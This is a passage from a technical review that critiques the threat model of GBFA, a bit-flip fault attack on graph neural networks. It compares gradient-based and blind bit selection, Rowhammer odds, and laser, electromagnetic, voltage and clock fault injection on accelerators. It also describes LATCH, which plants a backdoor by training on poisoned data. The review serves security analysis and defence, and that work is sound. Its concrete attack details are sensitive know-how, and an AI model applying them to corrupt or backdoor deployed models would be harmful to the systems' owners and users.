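The closest evidence for GBFA's hardware is weaker. ReGNN multiplies by its weights in *systolic arrays*, grids of small multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. Méndez Real and Salvador list a power attack on such an array, but its attacker knew the design of both the network and the accelerator, and the chip contained only the array.

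When extraction works, the gradients can be as good as the owner's, but the attacker is then a white-box attacker.

### A surrogate trained on queries

An attacker who can't recover the weights can query the victim's network and train a surrogate model on its outputs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call how closely the surrogate matches the original its *fidelity*. A close match may be enough for an attacker who wants to copy the service or design misleading inputs. A fault attacker, though, has to know which weight in the victim's memory to change, and a surrogate can match every output of the victim's network while having different weights.

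If a ReLU neuron has an incoming weight of 0.4 and an outgoing weight of 0.6, doubling the first to 0.8 and halving the second to 0.3 doesn't change the network's output, because the product is still 0.24. But the gradient for the incoming weight halves and the gradient for the outgoing weight doubles, so a search that ranks weights by gradient could pick a different target.

Swapping neurons also leaves the output unchanged, and the 16 hidden neurons of GBFA's GraphSAGE network on Cora can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders. Even the reconstruction by Milli and colleagues, which provably matches the original function, recovers the neurons but does not determine their order or scale.

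A surrogate trained from scratch might still show which layer or kind of parameter is fragile, but an attacker can't rely on it to pick out individual weights in the victim's memory. There seem to be no published measurements of how well a surrogate's weight gradients match the victim's.

Surrogates work better when they replace only the part of the network that the attacker doesn't plan to change. In Groan, for example, the attacker had the real encoder and trained a substitute decoder to get approximate gradients for the encoder's actual weights.

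### Trying faults and watching the loss

The last route needs no copy of the model. The attacker flips one bit on the device, runs the test set, records the change in the loss, and restores the bit. Milli and colleagues do something similar with inputs when a service returns only outputs, changing each input slightly in turn and observing how the output changes. The attacker needs a fault to change a weight, rather than the single query needed to change an input.

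The GraphSAGE network on Cora has 23,040 weights of 32 bits each, and 112 of those weights are in the last layer.

| Part of the network | Weights | Trials for every bit | Trials for the top exponent bit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 23,040 | 737,280 | 23,040 |
| Last layer | 112 | 3,584 | 112 |

In every trial, the attacker must flip a chosen bit and then undo the flip, either with a second fault or by reloading the model. Kummer and colleagues cite rates of up to roughly 50 precise flips in five hours. At that rate, testing every bit in the last layer would take about 15 days, and testing the whole network would take more than eight years, assuming that reloading takes no time. Faster fault injection would shorten this, as would testing only the top exponent bits, where flips usually do the most damage.

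Computing the loss also requires the network's probabilities. If the device returns only labels, the attacker has to use accuracy instead, which many flips won't visibly change.

Strictly speaking, the attacker doesn't get gradients by measuring how bit flips change the loss, because flipping a high bit changes a weight too much to approximate one. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 changes it by only 6 × 10⁻⁸, but rounding would probably hide the effect on the loss. For choosing which bits to flip, though, a measured effect is better than a gradient because it shows what the flip does.

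Of these routes, this one best fits the claim that the attacker knows nothing about the model, because the attacker never has to learn a weight's value. They do have to know where the weights are stored. But the trials make the gradients unnecessary, since an attacker who has measured the damage from each flip can repeat the worst ones.

### Which readings of GBFA's assumption are consistent

GBFA's threat model makes the most sense if the attacker starts with no knowledge of the model and then extracts it. The attacker can then compute real gradients and read the current value of each bit, which GBFA's flip rule needs. This reading also fits the experiments best, because Kazemi Abharian and Dinakarrao ran the attack in software on networks they had trained themselves, so they had exact gradients. But the attacker must first extract the model successfully, a step that is missing from the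 threat model and that researchers have so far shown mostly on microcontrollers and very small networks.

The assumption would also be consistent if "the gradients" were those of a surrogate model. The attacker would then need some way to match the surrogate's weights to the victim's. The accuracy figures in *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* would also be weak evidence of how well the attack works, because the experiments did not include a surrogate.

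The accelerator itself supplies gradients only if the model is still being trained on the device. To have the gradients without the model, an attacker would have to read them from the device's memory but somehow be unable to read the weights, since an attacker who can also read the weights has the model.

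## How much gradients add to the damage

A bit-flip attack involves three choices: which weight to change, which of its bits to flip, and whether the weight should rise or fall. Almalky and colleagues ask nearly the same three questions when they describe what an attacker loses without gradients. In 8-bit networks, gradients help enormously with choosing the weight but add very little to the choice of bit, and the direction they give can be wrong.

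### Choosing the bit and the direction

A stored bit can only be 0 or 1, but the gradient calculation treats it as a number that can change smoothly. As bit i of an 8-bit weight w rises, w changes at a rate of s × v_i, where s is the scale and v_i is the bit's place value (−128 for the sign bit, 2^i for the others). By the chain rule,

∂L/∂b_i = (∂L/∂w) × s × v_i

In the earlier example, a weight of 0.50 has the code 00110010 at a scale of 0.01. The table gives the gradients of the code's top four bits for two possible values of the weight's gradient.

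| Bit | Value now | Place value | Bit's gradient if the weight's is 3 | Bit's gradient if the weight's is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b7 (sign) | 0 | −128 | −3.84 | 3.84 |
| b6 | 0 | 64 | 1.92 | −1.92 |
| b5 | 1 | 32 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| b4 | 1 | 16 | 0.48 | −0.48 |

To raise the loss, the attacker flips a 0 bit whose gradient is positive or a 1 bit whose gradient is negative. If the weight's gradient is 3, the best such flip is b6, which raises the weight to 1.14. If it is −3, the best is the sign bit, which lowers the weight to −0.78. A gradient of 300 would lead to the same choice as a gradient of 3, because it multiplies every entry in the column by 100. Within one weight, the best flip therefore depends only on the gradient's sign, the number format and the stored bits. An attacker who can read the weight but has no gradient can narrow the choice to two bits.

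One of the two is always the sign bit, and flipping it changes the weight the most. A search that compares bits across a whole layer will therefore mostly pick sign bits. Abumandour and colleagues cite RADAR, a defence whose designers observed this.

*SBFA* (2025), an earlier attack from the group behind *TFL*, chooses which bit of a weight to flip without using a gradient. It picks the flip that changes the weight most while keeping it within the normal range of its layer, so that the corrupted value doesn't stand out. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and one of them is 0.5 in a 16-bit floating-point format. Flipping the top exponent bit would change it to 32,768, far out of range. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, the largest change still allowed. The attack uses the gradient only to compare weights, with the same impact score as *TFL*.

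### Choosing among millions of weights

The 2019 experiments on ResNet-18 show how much the choice of weight matters. Rakin and colleagues ruined the 8-bit network with 13 chosen bit flips, while 100 random flips did almost no harm. Since one of each weight's eight bits is its sign bit, about 12 of the random flips would have hit sign bits by chance. That is nearly as many as the 13 chosen flips, but they were in the wrong weights.

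Choosing a weight includes choosing its layer, and the most vulnerable layer varies between networks. When Rakin and colleagues confined their search to a single layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, on a task with ten classes, twenty flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing, while twenty in the last layer left it at 85%. They suggest that an early error grows as it passes through the later layers. But they found that the damaging flips were spread more evenly across layers in ResNets, and GBFA did the most damage to three of its four networks on Cora by attacking the last layer.

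An attacker can use gradients to find the fragile layers without such a rule. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The attack ranks bits across the whole model by multiplying each weight's gradient by the change that a flip would make to the weight. Most of the top-ranked bits were in a few layers that generate the movements, although the method does not single out those layers in advance.

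### When the estimate fails

Multiplying the gradient by the change in the weight gives a first-order estimate of how much the flip changes the loss. The estimate is accurate for small changes, but many bit flips change the weight by a large amount.

The earlier one-weight network has output wx and loss ½(wx − t)². If w is 0.5, x is 2 and t is 1.2, the output is 1, the loss is 0.02 and the gradient is −0.4. Two of the possible flips in the 8-bit format above have the following effects.

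| Flip | Change in the weight | Predicted change in the loss | Actual change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign bit | −1.28 | +0.51 | +3.79 |
| b6 | +0.64 | −0.26 | +0.56 |

For the sign bit, the estimate gets the direction right but is seven times too small. For b6, it has the wrong sign. An attacker who followed the flip rule would leave b6 alone, although flipping it makes the loss 29 times as large. The weight starts slightly too low, and the flip pushes it far past the best value. The exact change in this network is

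gradient × Δw + ½x²(Δw)²

The second term is always positive and grows with the square of the change, so for a large flip it can outweigh the first. This is probably common in trained networks, because training drives the gradients towards zero.

The problem is much worse with 32-bit floating-point weights. If the top exponent bit is 0, flipping it multiplies the weight by 2^128, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is proportional to w × ∂L/∂w. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) uses this product to rank top bits and to predict which flips will raise the loss. But the gradient at a weight of 0.5 is a poor guide to the loss at a weight of 10^38. The weight's sign may be a better guide, since the usual activation function sets large negative values to zero.

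According to the same paper, the gradients of the other weights become zero once a top bit has flipped. The attacker would then gain nothing by recomputing them, so the method uses the original gradients to pick a set of bits and flips them all together.

Two flips that each raise the loss may also partly cancel each other out, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* notes that a ranking computed only once ignores such interactions. Progressive bit search catches some of these cases because it recomputes the gradients after every flip. In one of the 60 runs that Rakin and colleagues report on small image classifiers, the search undid one of its own flips.

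### GBFA against random flips

GBFA picks its weights at random, so gradients affect only its choice of bit and direction. The derivation above suggests that gradients should add little to that choice.

Kazemi Abharian and Dinakarrao compared GBFA with random flips in *Bit-Flip Fault Attack*, at the lowest rate that made accuracy fall.

| Network and dataset | Share of weights | Before | After random flips | After GBFA |
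|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, Cora | 1 in 10,000 | 78.0% | 74% | 51% |
| GCN, Cora | 1 in 1,000 | 81.0% | 81% | 80% |
| GCN, PubMed | 1 in 10,000 | 78.3% | 78% | 77% |
| GraphSAGE, PubMed | 1 in 1,000 | 76.9% | 76% | 75% |
| GIN, Cora | 1 in 100 | 64.0% | 64% | 63% |
| GIN, PubMed | 1 in 100 | 61.3% | 61% | 60% |

The attacks differ by one point in five of the six cases and by 23 points in the sixth, GAT on Cora. The one-point gaps are weak evidence of any advantage, especially as the networks in those cases lost only one or two points under GBFA. A comparison at a higher rate would have been more informative.

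The table leaves out GraphSAGE on Cora, the network used for the single-flip result in the paper's abstract. The figure for GIN on Cora also conflicts with the paper's layer-by-layer results. In those, GBFA at the same rate reduced the network's accuracy to between 33% and 58%, depending on which of the first four layers it attacked, so the true gap might be from 6 to 31 points.

Even the large gap for GAT can't be attributed to gradients. The random attack picks weights from the whole network and GBFA picks them from one layer, so the attacks differ in the layer they hit as well as in the bit and direction of the flip. The number format alone may explain much of the gap. An attack on one weight in 10,000 makes about ten flips in this network. If each flip lands on a random bit of a 32-bit weight, the chance that any of them hits a top exponent bit is 27%. An attacker who always aimed for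 that bit could hit it with all ten flips without computing anything.

A proper control would attack the same randomly chosen weights in the same layer, with the same number of flips, and vary only how the attacker picks the bit:

- at random;
- always the top exponent bit;
- by GBFA's gradient rule.

To measure how much the gradient adds, the damage from GBFA's gradient rule can be compared with the damage from always flipping the top exponent bit. GBFA skips some of the weights it draws, so both attacks must make the same number of flips. The comparison would also need many random draws, since a few weights can decide the outcome. A separate run that picked the weights with the largest gradients in the layer would show how much damage GBFA loses by drawing weights at random.

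### Damage without a gradient search

The idea that an attacker needs no gradients to damage a floating-point network dates back to at least 2019. Hong and colleagues estimated how often a single bit flip would make VGG-16 lose more than a tenth of its accuracy on a 1,000-class task.

| Attacker | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Knows the model and can hit any bit | 100% |
| Doesn't know the model but can hit the top exponent bit of some weight | 42.1% |
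| Can't control where the flip lands | 1.32% |

Knowing the model makes success 2.4 times as likely, while being able to hit the top exponent bit makes it 32 times as likely. The factor of 32 follows from the lowest estimate's assumption that only one bit in 32 matters. The number format also determines which direction of flip does damage. In five smaller networks, every damaging flip that Hong and colleagues counted changed a 0 to a 1.

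They also simulated blind Rowhammer attacks on VGG-16, using records of which bits flip in 12 real memory setups. Each run allowed up to 300 attempts, and the flips could land anywhere in the victim program's memory. On average, 15.6 of 25 runs per setup did serious damage, with a range of 1 to 24. This rate is far above 1.32% because a run could flip many bits. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program.

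These results apply to floating-point networks. When Hong and colleagues tested an 8-bit version of a small digit classifier, they found no parameter in which a single bit flip could lower accuracy by a tenth.

Later work suggests that searches of 8-bit networks can be much shorter than the early ones. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that one well-chosen sign flip lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50 by 99.4%, whereas Rakin and colleagues had needed 11 flips. The attacker uses no data and avoids the repeated forward and backward passes of earlier searches. This is good evidence that a long search on real images is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that gradients are, because the attacker could still use a single forward and backward pass.

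Almalky and colleagues say their gradient-free attack on language models does as much damage as gradient searches do. However, they compare the methods only on the attacker's knowledge, data and memory use. They did not run them side by side on the same models, so it is unclear how many fewer bit flips a gradient search would have needed.

### Whether the chosen bit can flip

A search for the best bit to flip may pick one stored in a cell that won't flip. Abumandour and colleagues model this for Rowhammer, where only a small share of memory cells are vulnerable. They assume that each cell has the same probability p of being vulnerable, independently of the others, and that the attacker has searched m pages of memory for vulnerable cells. A page is 4 KiB, or 32,768 bits.

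An exact bit has a fixed position within its page, so each searched page offers one chance of a vulnerable cell in the right place:

P(exact) = 1 − (1 − p)^m ≈ mp

If the attacker will accept any of k target bits on a page, each searched page offers k chances:

P(any) = 1 − (1 − p)^(mk)

At 0.01 vulnerable bits per million, p is 10⁻⁸. A search of 1 GiB covers 262,144 pages, so the chance of being able to flip one exact bit is 0.0026, or about 1 in 380. CoarseHammer can use a flip in any bit of a network's biases and other high-precision parameters, and its chance of landing at least one flip is between 0.948 and 1.000 across six image classifiers. The 0.948 figure corresponds to roughly 1,100 target bits per page, or only about 35 biases of 32 bits each. One flip doesn't guarantee that the network fails, so these probabilities are not success rates for the whole attack.

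A gradient search usually produces a list of bits, all of which have to flip. An earlier white-box attack needed an average of 28 flips on one small network. Under the model, the probability that all 28 bits in such a list flip is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³.

That number depends on the memory being very resistant. Earlier researchers measured 40 memory modules and found between 0.11 and 2,065 vulnerable bits per million, with a median of 33. At the median rate, the same formula makes a single exact bit almost certain to be available. The formula also underestimates the chance of finding a whole list of bits, because it divides the searched pages evenly among them. For 13 exact bits at the median rate, it gives a chance of about 1 in 12,000. If any searched page could serve any of the bits, the chance would be over 99%. Accepting any bit therefore helps on resistant memory, but the formula exaggerates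 the advantage on ordinary memory.

### CoarseHammer against the gradient searches

In their simulations, Abumandour and colleagues dropped the even division and let any searched page hold any target. They compared CoarseHammer with the 2019 search and DeepHammer, which both use the weights and test data, and with B3FA, which they gave 90% of the weight bits. They tested six image classifiers at four rates of vulnerable memory bits, from 0.01 to 10 per million, with 400 simulated memories for each combination.

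CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to chance more often than the other three attacks in all 24 combinations. At the lowest rate it did so in up to 84% of runs, and the others never did. The 2019 search and B3FA failed at every rate because they choose which bits to target before finding out which can flip, so few of their intended flips succeed. DeepHammer, which searches only among the bits that can flip, flipped more bits than CoarseHammer on every network at the two lowest rates but did less damage.

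The ranking depends partly on the definition of success. When Abumandour and colleagues counted any run that lost a tenth of the model's original accuracy as a success, DeepHammer beat CoarseHammer in four of the 24 combinations. The strict definition puts gradient searches at a disadvantage because they stop when accuracy on their own small batch of images reaches chance. Even when every bit flip succeeded, the 2019 search left ResNet-50 with 13.0% accuracy on the test images, just above the 11.2% that counted as chance.

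Placement explains only part of CoarseHammer's lead. Even when every flip succeeded, the 2019 search needed 6 to 19 flips to bring four of the classifiers to chance accuracy, while the median successful CoarseHammer run needed 2 to 4. Random flips in the high-precision parameters did more damage per flip than chosen flips in the 8-bit weights. Random flips across a whole classifier usually do little damage because the 8-bit weights hold 90.3 to 99.8% of its parameter bits, so nearly every flip lands there.

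This explanation fits language models less well. Their 8-bit weights hold over 99.96% of the bits, so 64 random flips would hit a high-precision parameter in at most 2.5% of runs. Yet random flips reduced at least one of the models to chance-level performance in as many as 12.5% of runs, so the 8-bit weights must contain some very damaging bits too.

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced CoarseHammer, and all four of its memory rates are below the median of the 40 measured modules. The attacks also have different targets, since CoarseHammer hits biases at random, while the 2019 search and DeepHammer were designed to choose among the quantized weights. A gradient search over the same biases would show how much gradients add when the attacker already knows to target them. *SBFA* includes biases and normalization parameters in its search of language models, but Abumandour and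 colleagues did not test it against CoarseHammer.

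## What physical access lets an attacker do

GBFA's threat model assumes that someone with physical access to an accelerator can change exactly one chosen bit in each weight they attack. Few physical experiments come close to that precision. Most disturb far more than one bit, or something other than a stored weight, and sometimes the experimenters can't tell what they disturbed.

Physical access covers at least three abilities, and a device may allow one without the others. An attacker may be able to observe the device by probing its memory bus (as Hu and colleagues assume) or measuring its power use. Observation can reveal which layer is running, but it doesn't change any bits. An attacker who can reach the power supply or the clock can disturb the whole chip, and one who can bring a coil or a laser close to the chip can disturb a small part of it.

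Having the device does not by itself give an attacker any of these abilities. An attacker can probe a bus only if a probe can reach its wires. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to search for effective voltage glitches, but assumes that the attacker has already found a way to disturb the processor's supply. Circuit boards often carry capacitors that steady the supply voltage, and Hommes and colleagues mention that electromagnetic pulses avoid this complication.

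### Precision, invasiveness and design knowledge

*DeepLaser* (2018), an early attack on neural networks, ranks the common fault-injection methods by precision. Voltage and clock glitches are the least precise, electromagnetic pulses can target a location, and lasers can flip single bits. According to Liu and colleagues, this is mainly because a voltage or clock glitch often affects the entire system, while a laser affects only a small area.

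| Method | Finest effect in these experiments | Physical intrusion | Knowledge of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | one bit of a word in a microcontroller's memory | opening the chip's package | where the memory is and when the chip reads it |
| Electromagnetic pulse | one byte on a microcontroller | coil near the chip, package closed | sensitive spots, which a scan can find |
| Voltage glitch | one byte on a microcontroller | connection to the power supply | when the target operation runs |
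| Clock glitch | scores of 16 classes on an FPGA | control of the clock | order in which the design computes its outputs |

The injection method alone doesn't determine how precise an attack is. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks and rate five as highly precise. Three of those five used lasers, one used a clock glitch and one used electromagnetic pulses. Three other laser attacks get a low rating because they made a processor skip instructions in the network's activation functions, which changed the output but gave little control over the data.

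"Precise" in that list means the attacker can reproduce the change, however large. The electromagnetic attack with the high rating is Breier and colleagues' memory-chip experiment, in which a single pulse changed millions of bits.

Precise fault injection also costs more. According to Liu and colleagues, the first laser attack, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer, but it caused random faults.

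### Choosing single bits with a laser

Laser experiments on microcontrollers are the closest match to GBFA's chosen bit. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes one on a 32-bit chip with 128 kB of flash memory. While the processor reads a word from this memory, the laser can turn a 0 in that word into a 1. Moving the laser along one axis selects each bit of the word in order. Since the processor reads different weights at different times, the attacker would choose the bit by positioning the laser and the weight by timing it.

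The flash memory keeps the correct value, so the fault affects only that one read. An attacker who wants the same weight to be wrong in every inference would have to inject the fault again each time. Lasers can also flip bits stored in SRAM, where the wrong value stays until the device overwrites it.

An attacker who can change bits only from 0 to 1 can still damage some networks. GBFA's rule sometimes requires the opposite change, but in the floating-point networks where Hong and colleagues tested the direction of bit flips, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1.

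This precision may not carry over to modern accelerators. The smallest features on the microcontroller measured 90 nanometres, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment with single-bit and single-byte faults on a chip with 350-nanometre features. On a chip with much smaller memory cells, a laser spot of the same size would cover more of them.

### Millions of bits in a memory chip

Breier and colleagues measured what an electromagnetic pulse does to stored weights. They copied a segment of a network's weights, up to 4 MB, to a separate memory chip, fired one pulse at the chip, and read the contents back. They then put the damaged weights into the network and ran it on an ordinary GPU. Repeating this for every segment of four image classifiers in four number formats gave 352 damaged networks.

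One pulse changed 6.0 to 7.5% of the bits on average, depending on the format. In 4 MB, that is 2.0 to 2.5 million bits. If GBFA flipped one bit in every 32-bit weight in the same memory, it would change 3.1% of the bits.

The damage was highly repeatable. Pulses at the same position corrupted the same addresses on different days and after the chip had lost power. An attacker could therefore learn in advance what a pulse would do, but would have to accept whatever pattern of corruption resulted.

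The floating-point networks' accuracy collapsed because some weights turned into "not a number" (NaN) and others became enormous. In the 32-bit versions, about 1.3% of the weights in a segment became NaN, and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. In one segment of ResNet-18, the weights lay between −1.04 and 0.76 before the pulse and ranged up to about 3 × 10^38 in both directions after it. The one clear exception was a 16-bit VGG-11, which kept 63% accuracy when the pulse hit only its last 1.4 MB.

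The 8-bit networks did better only if the pulse hit the right part. The table gives their accuracy on a 1,000-class task, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| 8-bit network | Undamaged | Beginning hit | Middle hit | End hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.1% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
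| VGG-11 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |

The often-repeated result that the 8-bit VGG-11 keeps about 70% accuracy after a pulse therefore holds only for its middle segments. Most of these belong to a single layer of about 98 MB. A 4 MB segment is about 4% of that layer, and the pulse corrupted about 15% of the segment's bytes, so only about 0.6% of the layer's weights changed. The first few layers are small enough to fit together in one segment.

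Breier and colleagues attribute the general advantage of integers to their limited range, and add that a corrupted byte of all ones only sets a weight to its maximum. In two's complement, however, eight ones mean −1, and 11111110, which the pulses often produced, means −2. Many corrupted weights would then have ended up close to zero, where they do little harm. If so, some of the resilience comes from the pattern this chip produced, and faults that produced other values on another chip might do more damage.

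The memory in the experiment also had no error correction, a protection that a complete device might have. The network never ran on the hardware under attack.

### An accelerator in operation

The experiments on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 tested a real accelerator with the network loaded, but they show much less about which bits changed. Kučerák and colleagues removed the casing and first ran about 16,000 trials to find sensitive spots on the chip's package. They chose one spot and fired 256 single pulses at it for each combination of three networks and two conditions, 1,536 in all. After each pulse, they measured the network's accuracy on 512 images, then reloaded the network before the next trial.

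| Network and condition | No change | Small change | Lasting collapse | Device hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, running | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, running | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, running | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

An attacker who wants a lasting collapse can keep firing pulses, but any of them may instead hang the device, which the owner would notice. If earlier pulses didn't change the effect of later ones, the attacker would get a collapse before a hang about 62% of the time with ResNet-50 running (79 ÷ 127) and 32% of the time with VGG-11.

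The position of the pulse mattered a great deal. When Kučerák and colleagues fired pulses at 2,750 random positions while the device was idle, only three clearly caused a collapse. A wider coil didn't help, because at higher power it only hung the device.

The attacker can't choose the error either. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full outputs after 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of them, the network gave every image the same label, but that label varied between collapses even though the pulse settings stayed the same. In the other ten, the network assigned images to about half as many classes as usual.

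They also could not determine what the pulses had corrupted. It might have been weights, compiled instructions or settings that the device stores when it loads a network. Their timing was too coarse to link a pulse to a layer. They tested only one stick and did not run an equally long series without pulses, although the collapses cluster at particular spots, which would be hard to explain if the pulses had not caused them.

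These results are strong evidence that someone with a coil can ruin this accelerator's output without knowing anything about the network, but they don't support the assumption that the same person could flip a chosen bit.

### Steering the output with the clock

An attacker can't control individual bits with clock glitches, but two studies on FPGAs used them to control the kind of error. In *Derailed*, Ordoñez and Yang (2024) attacked three 8-bit image classifiers on an AMD accelerator design. The accelerator computes the last layer's class scores in order, up to 16 at a time. A glitch during the last layer therefore corrupts the scores of one group of classes, and if it raises one of those scores enough, the classifier predicts that class.

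The attackers found the last layer by glitching the inference at different moments and measuring accuracy on 300 images, which fell most when the glitch came near the end. They then used about 30,000 images to work out which moment affected which classes. With the best settings, 93% of images were classified into the chosen group of 16 classes with ResNet-50, 92% with MobileNetV2 and 81% with InceptionV1. Without a glitch, about 1.6% of images would be classified into a group of 16 out of 1,000 classes.

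Ordoñez and Yang call this a black-box attack, which is fair for the network, since the attacker needs neither the architecture nor the weights. The label fits the hardware less well, because in the experiment the glitch circuit sat inside the same FPGA as the accelerator and drove the clock of its multipliers, and the accelerator signalled the start of each inference. A real attacker might detect the start from power use, as the threat model suggests, but would still need a way to disturb that clock. The search also used test images, so the attacker has some data as well.

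Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, glitched an even later step, in which the hardware compares the finished scores to find the highest. One glitch made the comparison skip a chosen class, so images of that class got a different label. This worked 80 to 87% of the time and left the scores unchanged.

They also report that accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%, a drop of exactly 80 to 87 points. These figures probably describe images of the targeted class, because skipping one of ten handwritten digits could hardly lower the network's overall accuracy by 80 points.

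"Targeted" has another meaning here. As Hommes and colleagues point out, the attacker chooses which class the network will misclassify, but not which class it will output instead. They also object that both FPGA studies assume what they regard as a worst case, in which the attacker has the hardware design and can alter the internal clock. An attacker can know nothing about the network and still need detailed knowledge of the chip, which the usual labels don't cover.

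### LATCH and a backdoor planted beforehand

Hommes and colleagues came closer to making a small, chosen change without a laser. Their attack, LATCH, targets 8-bit networks on the ARM Cortex-M4, a common type of microcontroller. They first looked for a fault that changed one byte in a predictable way. One such fault set a single activation in the second layer to 127, the highest signed 8-bit value.

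This fault alone did not reduce a normal network's accuracy. The attacker therefore plants a backdoor before the device reaches its user, so that the network outputs a chosen class whenever that activation has that value. The attacker can do this by training the network on data in which 10% of the examples are altered. Without training data, the attacker can instead edit some of the trained network's weights by hand so that a high value at that one position produces the chosen class.

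The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended fault.

| Task and target of the fault | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, copying of the input image | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Digits, first layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Digits, second layer | 17.8% | 100% |
| Digits, one instruction in the second layer | 13.0% | not tested |
| Small photographs, second layer | 5.8% | 100% |

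Whenever the fault succeeded, the network gave the answer the attacker wanted. A low success rate is not much of an obstacle, because the attacker can keep trying. When 13% of attempts succeeded, the first success took a median of six attempts.

Voltage glitches look far more reliable in the table, even though they are supposed to be the cruder method. But the two methods ran on different boards, and the voltage-glitch board had a much slower clock, so the table doesn't show which method is better.

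LATCH assumes an attacker who knows the architecture and weights, has tampered with the network before delivery, and owns a copy of the target board to practise on. With these advantages, the physical attack only has to change one byte in one inference. Without the planted backdoor, an attacker would have to find a byte that already has that much effect on the network, and Hommes and colleagues found that networks tolerate such small changes well.

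### What an analyst knows and what an attacker needs

All these experimenters had help that an attacker might lack. Hommes and colleagues added signals to the program to mark when a layer ran, and they used a debugger to inspect the processor. This makes it easier to find out what a fault does, but an attacker who already knows which fault works may not need it. A threat model should therefore treat finding a fault that works separately from using it.

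Hossain and colleagues similarly distinguish between a security analyst and an attacker who use the same equipment. The analyst tests a device with its maker's permission and may have the source code, debug access and a program that signals when to inject a fault. The analyst wants to map every setting that causes a fault so that a defence can cover them all, while the attacker wants one that works repeatably. The attacker must be able to reach the board and its power supply, run and reset the target operation many times, and see its response, but doesn't need source code, debug access or an earlier map of the device's faults.

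Whether someone is an attacker or an analyst doesn't strictly determine what they know, since an attacker may also have obtained the source code. But only an analyst can mark when the target instruction runs by adding a signal just before it, because this requires both the program and permission to run an altered version. An attacker can instead compare power recordings to estimate when the operation runs.

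It is hard to tell from the results how much such knowledge helps. Hossain and colleagues tested two new search methods on an encryption routine, a password check and a simple loop. On encryption and the loop, the new methods needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than standard ones. On the password check, the standard methods found nothing in 5,000 attempts. But the standard methods searched the whole period in which the operation might run, while earlier analysis had shortened that period for the new methods by a factor of roughly 10 to 125, so some of their advantage must come from knowing more precisely when the operation might run.

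None of these targets was a neural network, and a network would probably make the attacker's search harder. An attacker who glitches a password check knows the fault worked when the device accepts a wrong password. But flipping one bit of one weight usually leaves a network's answers unchanged, so the attacker can't tell a successful fault from a miss. The network attacks avoid this problem by causing damage too large to overlook, as on the Neural Compute Stick, or by inspecting a copy of the device, as with LATCH.

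Settings found on one device may also fail on another. Kučerák and colleagues did not test their positions and voltages on a second stick, and they do not claim that the settings would work there. An attacker who can't practise on the victim's own device has to assume that settings found on another device will work on it.

### The gap between these faults and GBFA's

GBFA needs many faults, each of which changes one chosen bit in one stored weight, leaves the other bits unchanged, and lasts until the device reloads the network.

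| Experiment | What changed | How long it lasted | What the attacker could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser on flash memory | one bit, from 0 to 1 | one read | the bit |
| Breier and colleagues | 2.0 to 2.5 million bits | until rewritten | which segment of the network to hit |
| Kučerák and colleagues | unknown | until reload | neither the bits nor the error |
| Ordoñez and Yang | up to 16 class scores | one inference | the group of classes |
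| LATCH | one byte of an activation | one inference | one byte, after practice on a copy |
| GBFA (simulated) | one bit in each attacked weight | until reload | the layer and the bits |

The laser comes closest, and a laser aimed at SRAM might also meet the requirement that the fault lasts. But GBFA's attack with the fewest flips on the graph convolutional network with Cora still took 22, and the attack on the network's first layer would take thousands. If an attacker could hit each chosen bit as often as LATCH's electromagnetic pulses hit their byte (6 to 34% of the time), 22 flips would take roughly 65 to 380 attempts, and 9,171 flips would take 27,000 to 158,000. Any failed attempt might corrupt something else or crash the device. This estimate is generous to the attacker, because LATCH's attacker aims at the same byte every time, while GBFA's has to find a new target for each flip.

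An attacker with an electromagnetic coil could probably do a lot of damage to GBFA's floating-point networks by corrupting many bits at once. Such an attacker would not need gradients or a rule for choosing bits.

### Faults without physical access

Some attackers can cause faults without touching the device, because they share hardware with the victim, such as a memory chip in Rowhammer attacks or the power supply of a shared FPGA.

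Ordoñez and Yang describe DeepStrike, a 2021 attack by Luo and colleagues that overloads the power supply of a shared FPGA. It lowered the accuracy of a quantized network by at most 14%, and the attacker had to know the architecture. In another 2021 attack, by Sun and colleagues, software on the main processor lowered the voltage of an NVIDIA GPU. Accuracy fell by around 70%, but the attacker knew the whole model and used that knowledge to find the most sensitive targets. In a third attack, an attacker with no knowledge of the model lowered the voltage of an FPGA's on-chip memory. The network lost only 4.9% of its accuracy because the faults landed at random. These attacks used different hardware and networks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of knowing the model.

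The clock-glitch attack on AMD's accelerator could belong to either group. Ordoñez and Yang assume an attacker who can reach the accelerator through an interface or by sharing its resources. The circuit that caused the glitches was part of the FPGA's configuration, so someone able to place such a circuit there might not need physical access to the board.

Access and knowledge of the model therefore vary independently, and there are published attacks or experiments for all four combinations.

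| | Uses the weights | Doesn't need the weights |
|---|---|---|
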